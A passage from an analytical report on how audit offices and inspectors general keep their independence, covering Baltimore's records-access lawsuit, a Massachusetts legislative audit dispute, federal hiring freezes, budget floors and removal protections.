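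In April she widened the complaint. *Inspector general calls on court to force Scott administration to comply* (Reutter, 2026) reports her office's claim that the new restrictions, had they applied since 2018, would have stymied more than 100 of its 324 investigations. The office made this count for its own lawsuit, and the count depends on its judgment of what it could have found by other means. Even a much smaller number would matter, because the restrictions affect ordinary cases as well as those that reach the mayor's staff.

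#### The fight over who could represent her

The city first tried to remove Cumming's lawyers, Anthony May and Mark Stichel, who were working without pay. At the April hearing, a city lawyer argued that only the solicitor could retain counsel for part of the city government, saying "We are one city" and "it cannot sue itself" (Baltimore Brew, *Baltimore judge hearing the city's case against Inspector General Cumming appears skeptical*, 2026).

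On April 17, Judge Pamela White refused to disqualify the two lawyers. If she had agreed with the city, the case would probably have ended there, as the Chicago case had. Thompson would have been Cumming's only possible lawyer, and Thompson had already decided that the subpoenas were subject to the public records law.

White explained the problem more fully in August, when she refused to dismiss the case. Thompson had argued in a letter that no legal conflict of interest could exist because the inspector general's office was part of a single legal entity. White disagreed, finding that Thompson had claimed to represent both the mayor and the inspector general in a dispute between them. Thompson had declined to provide independent counsel to enforce the MONSE subpoenas while also limiting MONSE's responses to them. Under Maryland's professional rules, a lawyer has a conflict if the duty to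 one client limits or opposes the duty to another, and the charter's rule on the solicitor's role did not exempt Thompson from these duties. White concluded that Thompson should have stopped representing the inspector general.

Baltimore Brew's *A hearing next week in the legal battle* (2026) quotes a sharper remark White made earlier in the case, that the solicitor seemed to be "effectively substituting itself for the so-called court of competent jurisdiction." The charter let a court decide whether to enforce a subpoena, but the solicitor's control over litigation would have kept the question out of court.

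White also found that Cumming and the two board members had standing under Maryland's declaratory judgments law. She relied on state precedents that let courts settle disputes between parts of a government over their powers. The Illinois Supreme Court had read its state's law as offering Ferguson no such route. Cumming had two advantages over Ferguson. Voters had put her office's power to enforce subpoenas in the charter, and Maryland's courts were more willing to hear such disputes.

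#### The city's case for withholding records

Thompson set out the city's legal reasons in a letter to the mayor on February 6 (Baltimore Department of Law, *Recent Opinion from the Maryland Attorney General*, 2026). The Public Information Act requires officials to withhold certain material, including attorney-client communications and personnel, medical and financial information. Thompson argued that these rules apply when one government office asks another for records, and even when nobody has made a formal request. Because they are state law, a city charter cannot override them. She warned that leaving Cumming's access unchanged would be a knowing and willful violation.

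Thompson had some support for this view. The letter enclosed an opinion that the state attorney general's office had written for a state senator, and The Daily Record reported that the attorney general's office was siding with the mayor. The city also relied on *Montgomery County v. Shropshire*, a 2011 decision of Maryland's highest court. In that case, a county inspector general had asked for records of a police department's internal investigation, and an officer had gone to court to keep the personnel records confidential.

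White thought the public records law did not apply. The act treats a member of the public who asks to inspect a record as an applicant, but an inspector general who issues a subpoena is giving a legal order. She distinguished *Shropshire* because the county inspector general in that case had only made a request, and the county code allowed a subpoena only after a request had failed. Cumming's charter contained no such condition.

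This answers the claim that Cumming was an applicant, but it may not fully answer Thompson's other argument. If state law forbids an official to disclose a personnel file to anyone outside the listed exceptions, a subpoena issued under a local charter may not override that prohibition. White's August decision did not discuss the attorney general's opinion. An appellate court could agree with White about the solicitor's conflict of interest and still accept some of the redactions. Whether or not Cumming was right about the public records law, she needed her own lawyer to get a ruling on it.

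The city's concern about privilege is also reasonable in principle. Direct access to email servers may let an investigator read a lawyer's advice to officials, including advice about the investigator. *Mayor Scott is using 'aggressive' legal tactics in his IG dispute* (Opilo and Fenton, 2026) reports that in August the city released documents accusing Cumming of abusing her access. She denied monitoring employees' email live or snooping on their communications. According to *Baltimore inspector general responds to criticism and taunts by mayor's office* (Reutter, 2026), the public report in which she disclosed hostile messages about her office also said that a senior employee had told the city's technology office to block her office's access to that employee's email. A log of her office's searches, open to a judge or the advisory board, could show who was right about snooping without letting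 city managers cut off an investigation.

#### The September judgment and the appeal

White announced on September 16 that she would rule for Cumming in almost every respect, and issued her final order on September 21. The order required the city to restore the office's earlier system permissions and gave it 45 days, until November 5, to produce the records the office had subpoenaed in 2025 and 2026.

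The city appealed on the day of the order. The Appellate Court of Maryland paused the order until White had ruled on the city's request for a stay. She refused it on September 24, and the city renewed its request in the higher court. The next day a panel of three judges also refused, because the city had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. WCBM's *Baltimore City loses latest bid to pause OIG records order* (2026) reports that the panel also addressed the city's fear that its legal secrets would be exposed. The judges did not read White's order as giving Cumming the city's privileged communications from this lawsuit, and they understood it to bar her from disclosing privileged or confidential documents to others. An office can therefore read most of what it needs without reading its opponent's legal advice about the case.

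The city had also argued that it might have to review more than 2.1 million emails, at a cost of $1.9 million to $3.6 million. Cumming's office called this "a creature of the City's own making" because direct access would remove the need for the review. Each side assumed it was right about the law. The review may be unavoidable if the city must screen records for exempt material, but most of the expense is unnecessary if the inspector general may read the originals.

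The city's administration did not comply immediately after Cumming won in court. On September 28 she asked White to hold it in contempt for failing to restore direct access (Opilo 2026, *Baltimore IG asks court to hold Scott in contempt over records*). In October she said that her office had not yet received any of the documents the court had ordered. She has since announced that her office has the MONSE records, about a year after she requested them (WMAR-2 News, *Baltimore Inspector General obtains records previously allegedly shielded by mayor*). The announcement covered only the request behind the original suit, not the many later subpoenas or the server permissions.

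The legal question also remains open. Plymyer (2026), in *What we've learned from the battle*, says the appellate court may not rule on the merits until late 2027. Plymyer, a critic of the administration, sees no good reason for the appeal, because employees who follow a court order cannot be liable for knowingly breaking the public records law. This fairly answers the warning in Thompson's letter, but it doesn't address the city's other reason for appealing, which is that investigators cannot forget privileged documents they have read if the city later wins.

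#### How many subpoenas the city left unanswered

Press reports give different numbers of subpoenas because they count different things. *Judge denies city's request for reconsideration in Baltimore inspector general lawsuit* (Shen, 2026) refers to more than 60 that Cumming had issued since losing direct access in January. Some of these may have been answered in full or in part. CBS News' *Baltimore city has not provided any court-ordered documents ahead of November deadline* cites May, one of her lawyers, as saying that the city had failed to fulfill 49 recent subpoenas. This is one side's count, and outsiders cannot check it because the lawyers' list of outstanding subpoenas is under seal. The parties may also disagree about whether a heavily redacted answer fulfills a subpoena.

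The increase in subpoenas is more informative than the exact backlog. Cumming needed three internal subpoenas in her first eight years, then more than 60 in about eight months after the city cut off her direct access to its servers. Each one went through the Law Department. May argued that this forced her either to compromise an investigation or to tell the solicitor's office whom she was investigating. Losing direct access made her much more dependent on lawyers while the city was trying to take away her own lawyers.

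### Howard County's failed bill

The city's reading of the Public Information Act has affected other Maryland inspectors general. Howard County's code gives its inspector general "full and unrestricted access to all records and files," but the county has refused personnel files and other records under the state act. Kelly Madigan, who became the county's inspector general in January 2026, complains that she can subpoena someone's bank record but cannot get an employee's performance evaluation. WMAR-2 News' *Pressure on state resumes for inspector general records access fix* reports that her office had received 119 complaints and opened cases on 23 of them, and that she expects gaps in its first reports. Requests for records also involve more county staff in an investigation, which makes it slower and less confidential.

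The County Council voted three to two to reject Council Bill 69, which would have guaranteed her direct access. David Yungmann, who cast the decisive vote against it, said the problem should not exist and the county should not have to fix it. If Thompson is right that state law overrides local law, a county bill might have achieved little anyway. State delegate Chao Wu plans to reintroduce a bill to exempt the county's inspector general from the act, which was submitted late the first time and died in committee. A hearing is due on December 21, 2026. Another delegate wants to exempt all inspectors general.

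WMAR-2 News reports that the attorney general's office has issued no formal guidance, although Thompson had enclosed what she called an opinion from that office. Both could be true if the document was informal advice to the senator who requested it. Either way, lawyers for local governments have acted on a reading that one trial judge has since rejected for Baltimore.

Madigan calls a state exemption the cleanest remedy. It would settle the question for inspectors general who have no lawyers to sue with, and would do so before the Baltimore appeal ends. But if their counties found another ground for refusal, these inspectors general would still have no one to enforce the exemption.

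### The Massachusetts auditor and the Legislature

In Massachusetts, the attorney general represents state officers, including the auditor, in court and directs their lawsuits (Massachusetts General Laws, chapter 12, section 3). The state auditor, Diana DiZoglio, wants to audit the Legislature. The attorney general does not work for the Legislature. In 2024, more than 70% of voters approved a law authorizing such audits, but lawmakers have refused to cooperate, citing constitutional objections.

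DiZoglio announced in February 2026 that she had filed suit in the state's highest court. The dispute is now before Judge David Deakin in Suffolk Superior Court. She and the attorney general, Andrea Campbell, were still in dispute over the audit in late November, according to NewBostonPost's *Andrea Campbell Won't Say If She Voted for Diana DiZoglio* (2026).

Having an attorney general in charge has some advantages over the arrangement in Baltimore. Campbell is not subordinate to the legislative leaders, and a lawyer outside both offices can stop a weak case before it wastes public money. But an attorney general has to work with the Legislature, which passes the state's budget. An auditor could be kept from presenting a good claim because the attorney general found the dispute inconvenient or read the law differently. Being elected does not give DiZoglio control over her own litigation.

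The case has moved slowly since it reached Deakin. On November 17 the Senate argued that its part of the suit was moot because it had produced four categories of financial records in June. Athol Daily News' *'You can't have your cake and eat it too,' judge tells Senate* (2026) reports that Deakin suggested resolving the constitutional dispute over the auditor's authority before considering this argument. DiZoglio says her office has not seen a single financial receipt from lawmakers. Both claims could be true if the Senate's records did not include receipts.

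On December 2 lawyers for the House and Senate asked Deakin to dismiss the suit. They argued that the audit would violate the separation of powers by subjecting one branch of government to another's scrutiny. DiZoglio brought old legislative audits into the courtroom to show that there were precedents, according to Boston 25 News' *Judge weighs bid to dismiss lawsuit over voter-approved audit of Massachusetts Legislature* (2026). Deakin gave no date for a ruling. Smith's *A 'limited check,' or 'moving the goalposts?'* (2026) reports that Deakin signaled doubts about both the House's refusal and the courts' authority to intervene. Lawmakers are considering a bill that could narrow the audit's scope.

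Deakin's doubts recall the dismissal of GAO's suit in *Walker v. Cheney*. A lawyer can put an auditor's argument before a judge, but the judge may still decide that the dispute belongs to the political branches. This risk is greatest when the audited body is a legislature or the head of the executive. An inspector general's request for payroll records from a city program raises fewer constitutional difficulties.

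### Whether a government should speak with one voice

Baltimore's claim that a city cannot sue itself has a reasonable basis, since a city is one legal person and courts normally decide disputes between persons with opposing interests. A single legal office can also keep the city's positions consistent. If the inspector general's lawyer told a court that a contract was invalid while the solicitor was defending it, the contractor could use one lawyer's argument against the other. Voters can hold a mayor responsible for the city's litigation, but they have no direct way to do the same with an inspector general's lawyer. And when two parts of a government sue each other, taxpayers may have to pay for both sides.

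These reasons support central control of lawsuits with outsiders, such as contractors, lenders and injured residents, but they are much weaker in a dispute over an auditor's access to records. There is no outsider for the city to confuse, and the parties' interests are opposed even if they share a legal identity. Central control then lets the audited body's lawyer decide whether a judge will ever hear the auditor's side. The mayor's responsibility to voters does not help much, because voters cannot judge a decision to hide records whose contents they do not know.

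The claim that a government cannot sue itself is also too broad as a description of the law. GAO can sue agency heads, and Maryland's courts hear disputes among public bodies over their powers. Even the Illinois Supreme Court based its decision on the lack of a law giving Chicago's inspector general separate counsel, and legislators remain free to pass one.

An inspector general with a paid lawyer and an unrestricted right to sue might litigate constantly, taking minor disagreements to court or suing for publicity. A statute can limit this by allowing suits only to enforce a subpoena or an access right, and only after written notice and a short waiting period like those in GAO's procedure. The inspector general could not challenge the city's contracts or policies in court, and the solicitor would keep nearly all of the city's litigation.

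Another compromise would keep the government's lawyer as the normal representative but require outside counsel when that lawyer has a conflict. Its weakness is that someone has to decide whether a conflict exists. Thompson decided that none could exist, and Cumming got a different answer only because she had already found lawyers willing to appear. It would be better for a judge or an independent board to decide, and the office should be able to ask for that decision without the solicitor's consent. The same rule could apply when an attorney general declines to bring an auditor's case, so that the auditor could hire someone else.

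Cumming was able to continue her case because her lawyers worked for free, but donated work is a poor basis for a permanent safeguard. The appeal may run until late 2027, and another inspector general might not find lawyers willing to fight a city for that long. Private lawyers may also have clients who do business with the audited body. A statute that grants an audit office its own counsel would have to fund the lawyers' fees and let the office sign the contract itself. Otherwise, a solicitor who cannot veto the choice of lawyer could still refuse to approve payment.

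## Hiring, contracts and budget

Even if an audit office may choose its own lawyers, auditors, investigators and computer specialists, someone must still sign their contracts and pay them. Hiring authority is the legal power to choose and appoint the office's staff. Procurement authority is the legal power to sign contracts for goods and services without the audited body's approval. Neither power is much use without money, and neither necessarily brings control of the personnel office that advertises jobs and puts new employees on the payroll, or of the purchasing office that invites bids and pays suppliers. An inspector general with full authority to appoint an auditor can still wait months for the agency's personnel staff to process the appointment.

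Agency heads usually hold the personnel and contracting powers and delegate them to subordinates. According to CIGIE's guide, the Senate committee that reported on the 1978 Inspector General Act gave these powers directly to inspectors general because an agency might otherwise deny them "in order to hamper" an office's operations. In 2014 many inspectors general still used their agencies' personnel or purchasing staff, often because this cost less. That is reasonable for a small office, which would waste money on its own purchasing department. An inspector general who holds the legal power can stop using the agency's staff if they become obstructive, but building a replacement may take too long for an audit already in progress.

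### The power to choose staff

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code authorizes each inspector general to "select, appoint, and employ" the officers and employees the office needs. Appointments must follow the civil service rules on competitive hiring, and salaries must follow the General Schedule, the government's standard pay scale. For some purposes, such as the rules on senior executives and the reemployment of retired staff, each office counts as a separate agency, with the inspector general as its head. The Secretary of a department therefore cannot choose the department's auditors, although the executive branch still administers the rules the inspector general must follow when choosing them.

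The same section lets inspectors general hire temporary experts and consultants at a daily rate, up to a ceiling tied to senior federal pay. This could exclude specialists who earn much more in private work. An office can sometimes avoid the ceiling by buying the service from a firm, because the separate contracts provision sets no daily rate.

GAO has more freedom. Until 1980 it followed personnel rules administered by executive agencies that it also audited. The GAO Personnel Act of 1980 let the Comptroller General run a separate personnel system, with its own appointments, pay and appeals board, while keeping the merit principles that apply to the rest of the civil service. The District of Columbia gives its inspector general personnel authority over the office's employees, so the mayor's personnel department does not make the appointments. As in the federal arrangement, the inspector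 general chooses people within a government-wide system. GAO controls most of its own personnel system, which matters when an executive freezes hiring across the government.

### The federal hiring freeze

President Trump froze hiring across the executive branch on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Hiring Freeze* (2025) covered all executive departments and agencies "regardless of their sources of operational and programmatic funding," so a separate appropriations account did not exempt an inspector general's office. Agencies could not fill vacant civilian posts or create new ones unless an exemption applied. The order exempted posts related to immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and allowed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers the federal civil service, to grant other exemptions. The order did not cover GAO, which belongs to the legislative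 branch.

In July the President extended the freeze to October 15 and relaxed it for departments, but not for their inspectors general. OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze* explains that a department's head, chief of staff or another presidential appointee could approve a hire in writing, and the department could proceed one business day after sending OPM a copy. Inspectors general still had to work with OPM to determine how far the exemption for national security and public safety covered their staff, and to seek any other exemption. They could presumably justify the security and safety exemption more easily for an armed investigator than for an accountant.

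Sending inspectors general's hiring requests to OPM instead of their department heads kept the audited bodies from directly controlling their auditors' staff. The exception was OPM's own inspector general, who had to ask the audited body for permission. The government could have avoided the conflict for all inspectors general by letting them approve their own hires, as department heads did. Section 406 already treats them as agency heads for several personnel purposes.

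Executive Order 14356 replaced the freeze in October 2025 with longer-term controls. *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (Vought and Kupor, 2025), written by the directors of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and OPM, set out how they would work. Each agency had to form a hiring committee, with a majority of political appointees, to approve every vacancy the order covered. Until an agency submitted a staffing plan, it could generally hire only one person for every four who left. A footnote provided that OMB and OPM would design a separate staffing review for inspectors general "in consultation with" them, so inspectors general could comment on the process but the two executive agencies would decide it.

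#### What happened to the offices

The freeze stopped offices from replacing staff while the government was paying many of them to leave. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026) describes the deferred resignation program, which offered federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign at the end of September 2025. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee found that the Treasury's inspector general had lost nearly a third of the office's staff to the program and layoffs.

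In August, House Oversight Democrats (2025) sent agency heads a letter that quotes several of the offices. The inspector general's office at the Education Department had lost 20% of its staff since the start of fiscal year 2024 and had its fewest auditors in decades. Many of those who left were experienced, and the office described the leadership of its technology services as "decimated." The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general feared that the freeze and other staff reductions would delay future work. The Democrats were attacking the administration, but these details came from the offices. The letter does not name a post that OPM refused to exempt, and most of the losses it describes came from resignations and retirements, so the freeze matters in this account mainly because it made those losses harder to repair.

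The best figures on the results come from the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Partnership is a nonpartisan nonprofit that has criticized the President's changes to the federal workforce. Using OPM data, it found that by May 31, 2026, the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, these offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. The largest staff reductions coincided with the largest declines in investigative reports:

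| Department | Change in inspector general's staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Investigative reports compared with the 2020–2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Staff losses are a plausible cause, since inspectors general have wide discretion over which investigations to open and can drop optional work when people leave. They are probably not the only cause, because a 43-day government shutdown began in October 2025, during the period the Partnership measured, and the President had dismissed most of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general. A count of reports also gives a review of a whole program the same weight as a review of a single building. The Partnership saw little reason to think the offices had switched to fewer, more ambitious reports, but it did not measure the reports' quality.

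Congress had not cut these offices' average funding since fiscal year 2024, but their staff still fell by nearly a fifth. Rising salaries could explain a small part of the drop. A budget protects an audit office's staffing level only if the office is allowed to spend the money on staff.

### Keeping other people's staff out

Hiring authority also includes the power to refuse a candidate. Federal law gives unusually clear authority to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees the work of the intelligence agencies under the Director of National Intelligence. This inspector general has final approval over every candidate for a job in the inspector general's office.

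In May 2025 CIGIE told the House committee that the office of the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, had appointed a senior adviser to the inspector general, and that this created "significant independence issues." According to the House Oversight Democrats, the adviser sat in the inspector general's offices and attended meetings there but reported to Gabbard. The Democrats considered this plainly illegal. Gabbard's side could argue that the rule on candidates for employment did not apply because the adviser worked for the Director, not the inspector general. If that argument succeeded, the statute would protect the inspector general's control over hiring but would not stop the Director from placing her own staff in the office's meetings. A better law would also bar the audited body from assigning anyone to work in the office without the inspector general's consent.

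The practice seems to have spread. The Congressional Research Service notes recent reporting that some inspectors general's offices now have political appointees in management posts below the inspector general, which it calls a marked departure from precedent. An inspector general who shares the administration's aims may have chosen them freely. In that case, the inspector general's hiring authority has worked as written, and the threat to independence comes from the choice of inspector general.

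### Contracts

Section 406 also lets federal inspectors general buy audits, studies, analyses and other services from public agencies or private suppliers, but only within amounts "provided in advance by appropriations Acts." An inspector general therefore cannot sign a contract expecting Congress to provide the money later. The limit protects Congress's control of spending, but it can also deprive an office of outside help during a funding gap, when the office is short of its own staff. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general went through three funding lapses in fiscal year 2026, and the office blamed shutdowns for delaying a report to Congress that reached the public nine months after the period it covered.

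Contracting involves defining the work, inviting bids, checking the bidders, signing the agreement, giving the contractor access to the building or computer system, and approving the invoices. Procurement authority clearly covers signing the agreement, but an audited body that runs the other steps can still delay the work. A delay is harder to challenge than a refusal because the purchasing staff can usually point to other work in the queue. Even an inspector general who signs every contract personally still depends partly on the agency, because Section 406 requires the agency head to provide and maintain office space, equipment and communications services.

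The District of Columbia's inspector general can run a purchase from start to finish, not just sign the contract, because the office has procurement authority independent of the city's central contracting office. This authority is useful because the inspector general also hires the outside firm that audits the District's annual financial statements. If the mayor's contracting staff chose the firm, the government under audit would be selecting its own auditor.

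Baltimore's inspector general could not hire outside lawyers without the city solicitor's approval, which he refused to give. Two lawyers worked for her without pay, but few accountants or data specialists would work unpaid on an ordinary audit.

Limits on hiring can also restrict contracts, since an office that cannot fill a post might try to buy the same work from a firm. OPM's answers on the freeze prohibited agencies from contracting outside the government to circumvent it, and Vought and Kupor's later guidance barred the use of contractors to evade the one-for-four ratio. The rule makes sense where an agency wants to use contractors to hide the size of its workforce. But it also denied inspectors general the most obvious alternative to hiring, although a contract for a skill the office had never had would be easier to defend than one that replaced departed auditors.

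### Who decides the budget

When an audit office can hire and buy independently, the dispute over its independence moves to its budget. Legislatures have tried to protect that budget by making the office's original request public, guaranteeing it a share of government spending, and charging fees to the bodies it audits.

#### A public request and a separate account

US federal law relies mainly on publicity. Section 406 sets out the procedure:

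1. The inspector general sends the agency head an estimate of the money the office needs, including amounts for training and for CIGIE.
2. The agency head sends the President a proposed figure for the office, along with any comments from the inspector general.
3. The President's budget must show Congress the inspector general's original estimate separately from the amount the President requests. If the inspector general concludes that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the budget must include those comments too.

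The agency head and the President can both propose less than the inspector general asked for, but they cannot legally hide the difference. The Congressional Research Service, however, cites a 2018 report in which the minority staff of a Senate committee questioned whether the President was consistently following the procedure. It also finds it unclear whether all inspectors general interpret the law in the same way.

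Once Congress has appropriated money to an inspector general's separate account, the agency can take it only through established transfer procedures, which involve the appropriations committees. Where the inspector general shares the agency's account, the committees can still require notice before the agency moves the money. In 2013, Congress separately designated the offices of intelligence agencies' inspectors general as matters of special congressional interest because it was concerned that the agencies might cut the offices' budgets and staff.

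Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the President's budget for fiscal year 2027 would give inspector general offices in Cabinet departments an average of 12% less than in fiscal year 2024. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found proposed cuts of nearly 30% in some agencies. Congress had, on average, rejected earlier requests for cuts, and in August 2026 the Partnership was urging it to do so again. A disclosed budget request helps a legislature that wants a strong audit office and needs to know what it costs, but it doesn't protect the office if the legislature would also prefer a weaker one.

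The law that Congress passed for the District of Columbia in 1995 set a stronger rule. It required the mayor to forward the inspector general's budget estimates without revising them, and allowed the Council to comment on the estimates but not to change them. It also reserved the appropriated money solely for the office and required the mayor to pay it out in the installments and at the times the inspector general requested. This payment requirement guards against an executive that accepts the size of a budget and then fails to release the money.

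#### A guaranteed share

Some cities set a minimum budget for their oversight offices by law. New Orleans voters approved a charter amendment in 2008 that reserved at least 0.75% of the city's general fund for the inspector general and the ethics board. Chicago's municipal code sets the minimum at 0.14% of the city's total annual appropriations, a wider base than the general fund. A minimum in a charter is harder to remove than one in a code, because a council can amend its own ordinance but usually needs voters' approval to change a charter.

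A hypothetical city must give its inspector general at least 0.5% of the city budget. If the budget is $1 billion, this floor is $5 million. At $125,000 per employee for salary, benefits and overheads, the office can employ 40 people. The floor would prevent the council from cutting the office's budget to $3 million, enough for only 24 people, after an embarrassing report.

The office can still shrink without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose a recession cuts the city's budget by 10% while the cost of each employee rises by 4%. Suppose the city then moves its water department, which spends $100 million a year, into a separate authority whose budget the formula does not count.

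| | Budget the formula counts | Floor at 0.5% | Cost per employee | Full-time staff it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 million | $5.0 million | $125,000 | 40 |
| After the recession and the rise in costs | $900 million | $4.5 million | $130,000 | 34 |
| After the water department leaves | $800 million | $4.0 million | $130,000 | 30 |

The office has lost a quarter of its staff even though the city has complied with the formula every year. The inspector general may have as much to audit as before if the office's mandate still covers the water authority. A council can also give the office new duties without new money, or never vote it more than the minimum.

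The amount each office gets can also fall when more offices share the same funding, as happened in New Orleans. The independent police monitor, who reviews complaints about the police, also came to depend on the 0.75%. In 2016 voters divided it into fixed parts: 0.55% for the inspector general, 0.16% for the police monitor and 0.04% for the ethics board. This protected the smaller offices' shares from the larger one, but the total stayed at 0.75%.

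A city could reduce these problems by basing the share on average spending over several years, including the spending of every organization the office may audit, and setting a minimum dollar amount that rises with wages. Each change makes the formula harder to explain to voters and takes more of the budget out of the elected council's control. A percentage is also a poor guide to need, because a city with a large budget and few contracts may need less auditing than a smaller city that buys nearly everything from private firms.

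#### Charging the bodies under audit

An audit office can be funded by a levy on the bodies it audits, as some inspectors of private companies are. This can free the office from the annual budget, but only if those bodies have to pay.

After corruption cases against several county commissioners, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, extended the county's new inspector general program to its cities and towns in 2010. The charter amendment called for the county and the municipalities to share the cost, with a minimum based on 0.25% of the value of their contracts. Tying the funding to contracts makes some sense because the office's workload grows with the purchasing it oversees.

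More than a dozen municipalities went to court in 2011 to avoid paying for the county inspector general. A trial judge ruled for the county in 2015, but Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed in December 2016. It held that sovereign immunity, which protects governments from claims they have not consented to, shielded the municipalities from the charge, and that a countywide vote could not waive that immunity for them. The inspector general could still audit the municipalities, but the county had to pay for it. During the dispute the office worked with little more than half of its originally planned staff.

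The case shows that a levy on other governments needs authority from a legislature that can bind them, which in Florida meant the state, not the county. The municipalities had reason to object, because the county set up a program and billed them for part of it. Their residents also paid county taxes, so some could complain of paying twice. Until the courts settle the question, the audit office has to work without the money the audited bodies are withholding.

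### The inspectors' council loses its money

Each federal inspector general's office pays a share of its annual funding as a levy to CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. CIGIE keeps the money in a revolving account that does not expire at the end of the year. Congress has sometimes added a small sum for Oversight.gov, which publishes the offices' reports. The council trains the offices' staff and hosts websites and complaint hotlines for dozens of offices.

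On paper this arrangement is secure, since the contributors want the council to exist and the account carries over from year to year. The weak point was apportionment, the step in which OMB releases money to federal bodies. A body may not spend its funds until OMB has apportioned them, even if the money is already in its account. OMB's deputy director for management is also the council's executive chairperson.

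In September 2025 the council told Congress that OMB had decided not to apportion any money to it for fiscal year 2026. *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, by the advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, quotes the council as saying that funds were "currently being available in its no-year revolving account." In a letter quoted by the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*, Tammy Hull, the council's acting chair and the Postal Service's inspector general, warned that closing the council would mean losing shared services and savings built up over 17 years. Republican senators Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley wrote to Vought about the decision before the fiscal year began.

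The council shut down in October. Oversight.gov and the websites of a number of inspectors general went offline, so the public could not easily read many reports or use the online forms for reporting fraud. Some offices put up basic replacements. In a letter to OMB that month, House Oversight Democrats (2025) complained that these sites lacked the offices' reports and still greatly limited whistleblowers' ability to send confidential information. The government-wide shutdown that began at the same time does not explain the council's closure, because the council already had money and had announced OMB's decision the week before.

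OMB made funding available in November, after withholding it for more than a month. The council survived, but a House Republican bill reported in July 2026 would abolish it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might give the council a direct appropriation for all its work, which inspectors general have requested several times. This would make it clearer that Congress wanted the council to operate, and perhaps make a refusal to release the money harder to justify. But OMB could still withhold the money, because it apportions direct appropriations too. Releasing the money automatically on fixed dates would address the problem more directly, as would a rule like the District's that makes the executive pay when the inspector general asks.

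The episode also shows a risk of shared services. The council's web hosting could save a small office money and spare it from depending on its own agency's technology staff, but it left many offices dependent on one supplier whose funding a single executive agency could stop. An office that wants to keep receiving complaints during a dispute needs a backup that the executive agency cannot shut off.

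### The risk of waste

Governments have rules on hiring and purchasing because officials without them have often favored friends, overpaid suppliers and skipped competition. Officials in an audit office could do the same, which would embarrass the office. A guaranteed budget may increase the risk, since the office receives the money whether or not it has useful work to do. A small office that runs its own personnel and purchasing departments will also duplicate services that the government already has.

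There is also a democratic argument for applying hiring controls to audit offices, since a President or mayor elected to reduce the size of government can reasonably ask why one group of employees should be exempt. Vought and Kupor presented the controls as a way to direct staff to the most important work, and inspectors general cannot assume that every post in their offices meets that standard.

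Inspectors general answer that their work more than pays for itself. CIGIE's annual report for fiscal year 2024 claimed $18 in returns for each dollar spent, and the House Oversight Democrats repeated the figure in their August letter. The figure has the same weakness as the council's earlier claims of savings. It is also an average, so it is weak evidence of what one more auditor would find, since an office could return $18 per dollar overall and still have a team that produces nothing.

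GAO's experience suggests that the concern about flexibility is fair. After Congress gave the Comptroller General more control over pay in 2004, GAO withheld annual increases in 2006 and 2007 from some employees whose work was satisfactory, because a study had found that they were paid above the market rate. Many employees thought the study and the decisions were unfair. Analysts voted to form a union in 2007, and in 2008 Congress required GAO to compensate affected staff. Although separate control of personnel had protected GAO from the executive branch, it did not protect employees from a disputed decision by GAO's leaders.

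Most of this objection concerns exemption from the rules, but an audit office can follow the same rules as everyone else without needing the audited body's approval. Section 406 already takes this approach to hiring, and a law could do the same for purchasing. The office would award contracts competitively under the government's ordinary rules and publish them, and an outside auditor would check them afterwards. To avoid duplication, a small office could buy personnel and purchasing services from another audit office, provided it could change suppliers. Federal inspectors general may share a lawyer in much the same way.

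Money is harder to supervise in this way, because anyone who can cut wasteful spending can also cut the budget of an office whose audits are inconvenient. A legislature could let the office keep a modest reserve and return other unspent money, which would limit the waste from a generous minimum budget. During a general hiring freeze, it could let the inspector general approve exemptions that fit within the budget already voted and report each one. The office would still have to justify its hires to the legislators who set its budget.

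## Appointment, removal and changes to the office's powers

An audit office with its own lawyers, staff and money can still lose its independence if the audited government can dismiss its head, leave the post empty, or amend the law that created the office. A dismissal or vacancy doesn't change the office's legal powers, such as its right of access and its authority to hire. An amendment may also keep those powers but add conditions that make them slower to use.

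### Rules that protect the head of an office

Legislatures have mainly used four rules to protect the head of an audit office.

| Rule | How it works | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | The government must tell the legislature in advance that it will remove the head, and why | Sudden or unexplained dismissal | Dismissal for any reason the government will state |
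| Removal only for cause | The government must prove a listed ground, such as neglect of duty | Dismissal over an unwelcome report | Refusal to reappoint the head when a term ends |
| Fixed term | The head serves a set number of years | Uncertainty about when the post comes up for renewal | Early dismissal, unless removal also requires cause |
| Independent appointment board | People outside the audited government choose the head | Selection of a friendly auditor | Influence through whoever appoints the board |

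Most US inspectors general are protected from removal only by a notice rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule in the Inspector General Act covers 63 of the 70 federal inspectors general, and all but two serve indefinitely. Where a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must consent in writing to a removal. The Postal Service's inspector general has stronger protection, because removal requires the agreement of seven of the nine postal governors and is allowed only for cause. However, the Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term and can be reappointed any number of times, which creates an incentive to stay on good terms with the governors as the term ends. A single long term would remove that incentive.

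Federal law also requires nearly all inspectors general to be chosen for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations, without regard to political affiliation. Their council recommends candidates for vacant posts, but the President or the agency head makes the choice.

### The notice rule before 2025

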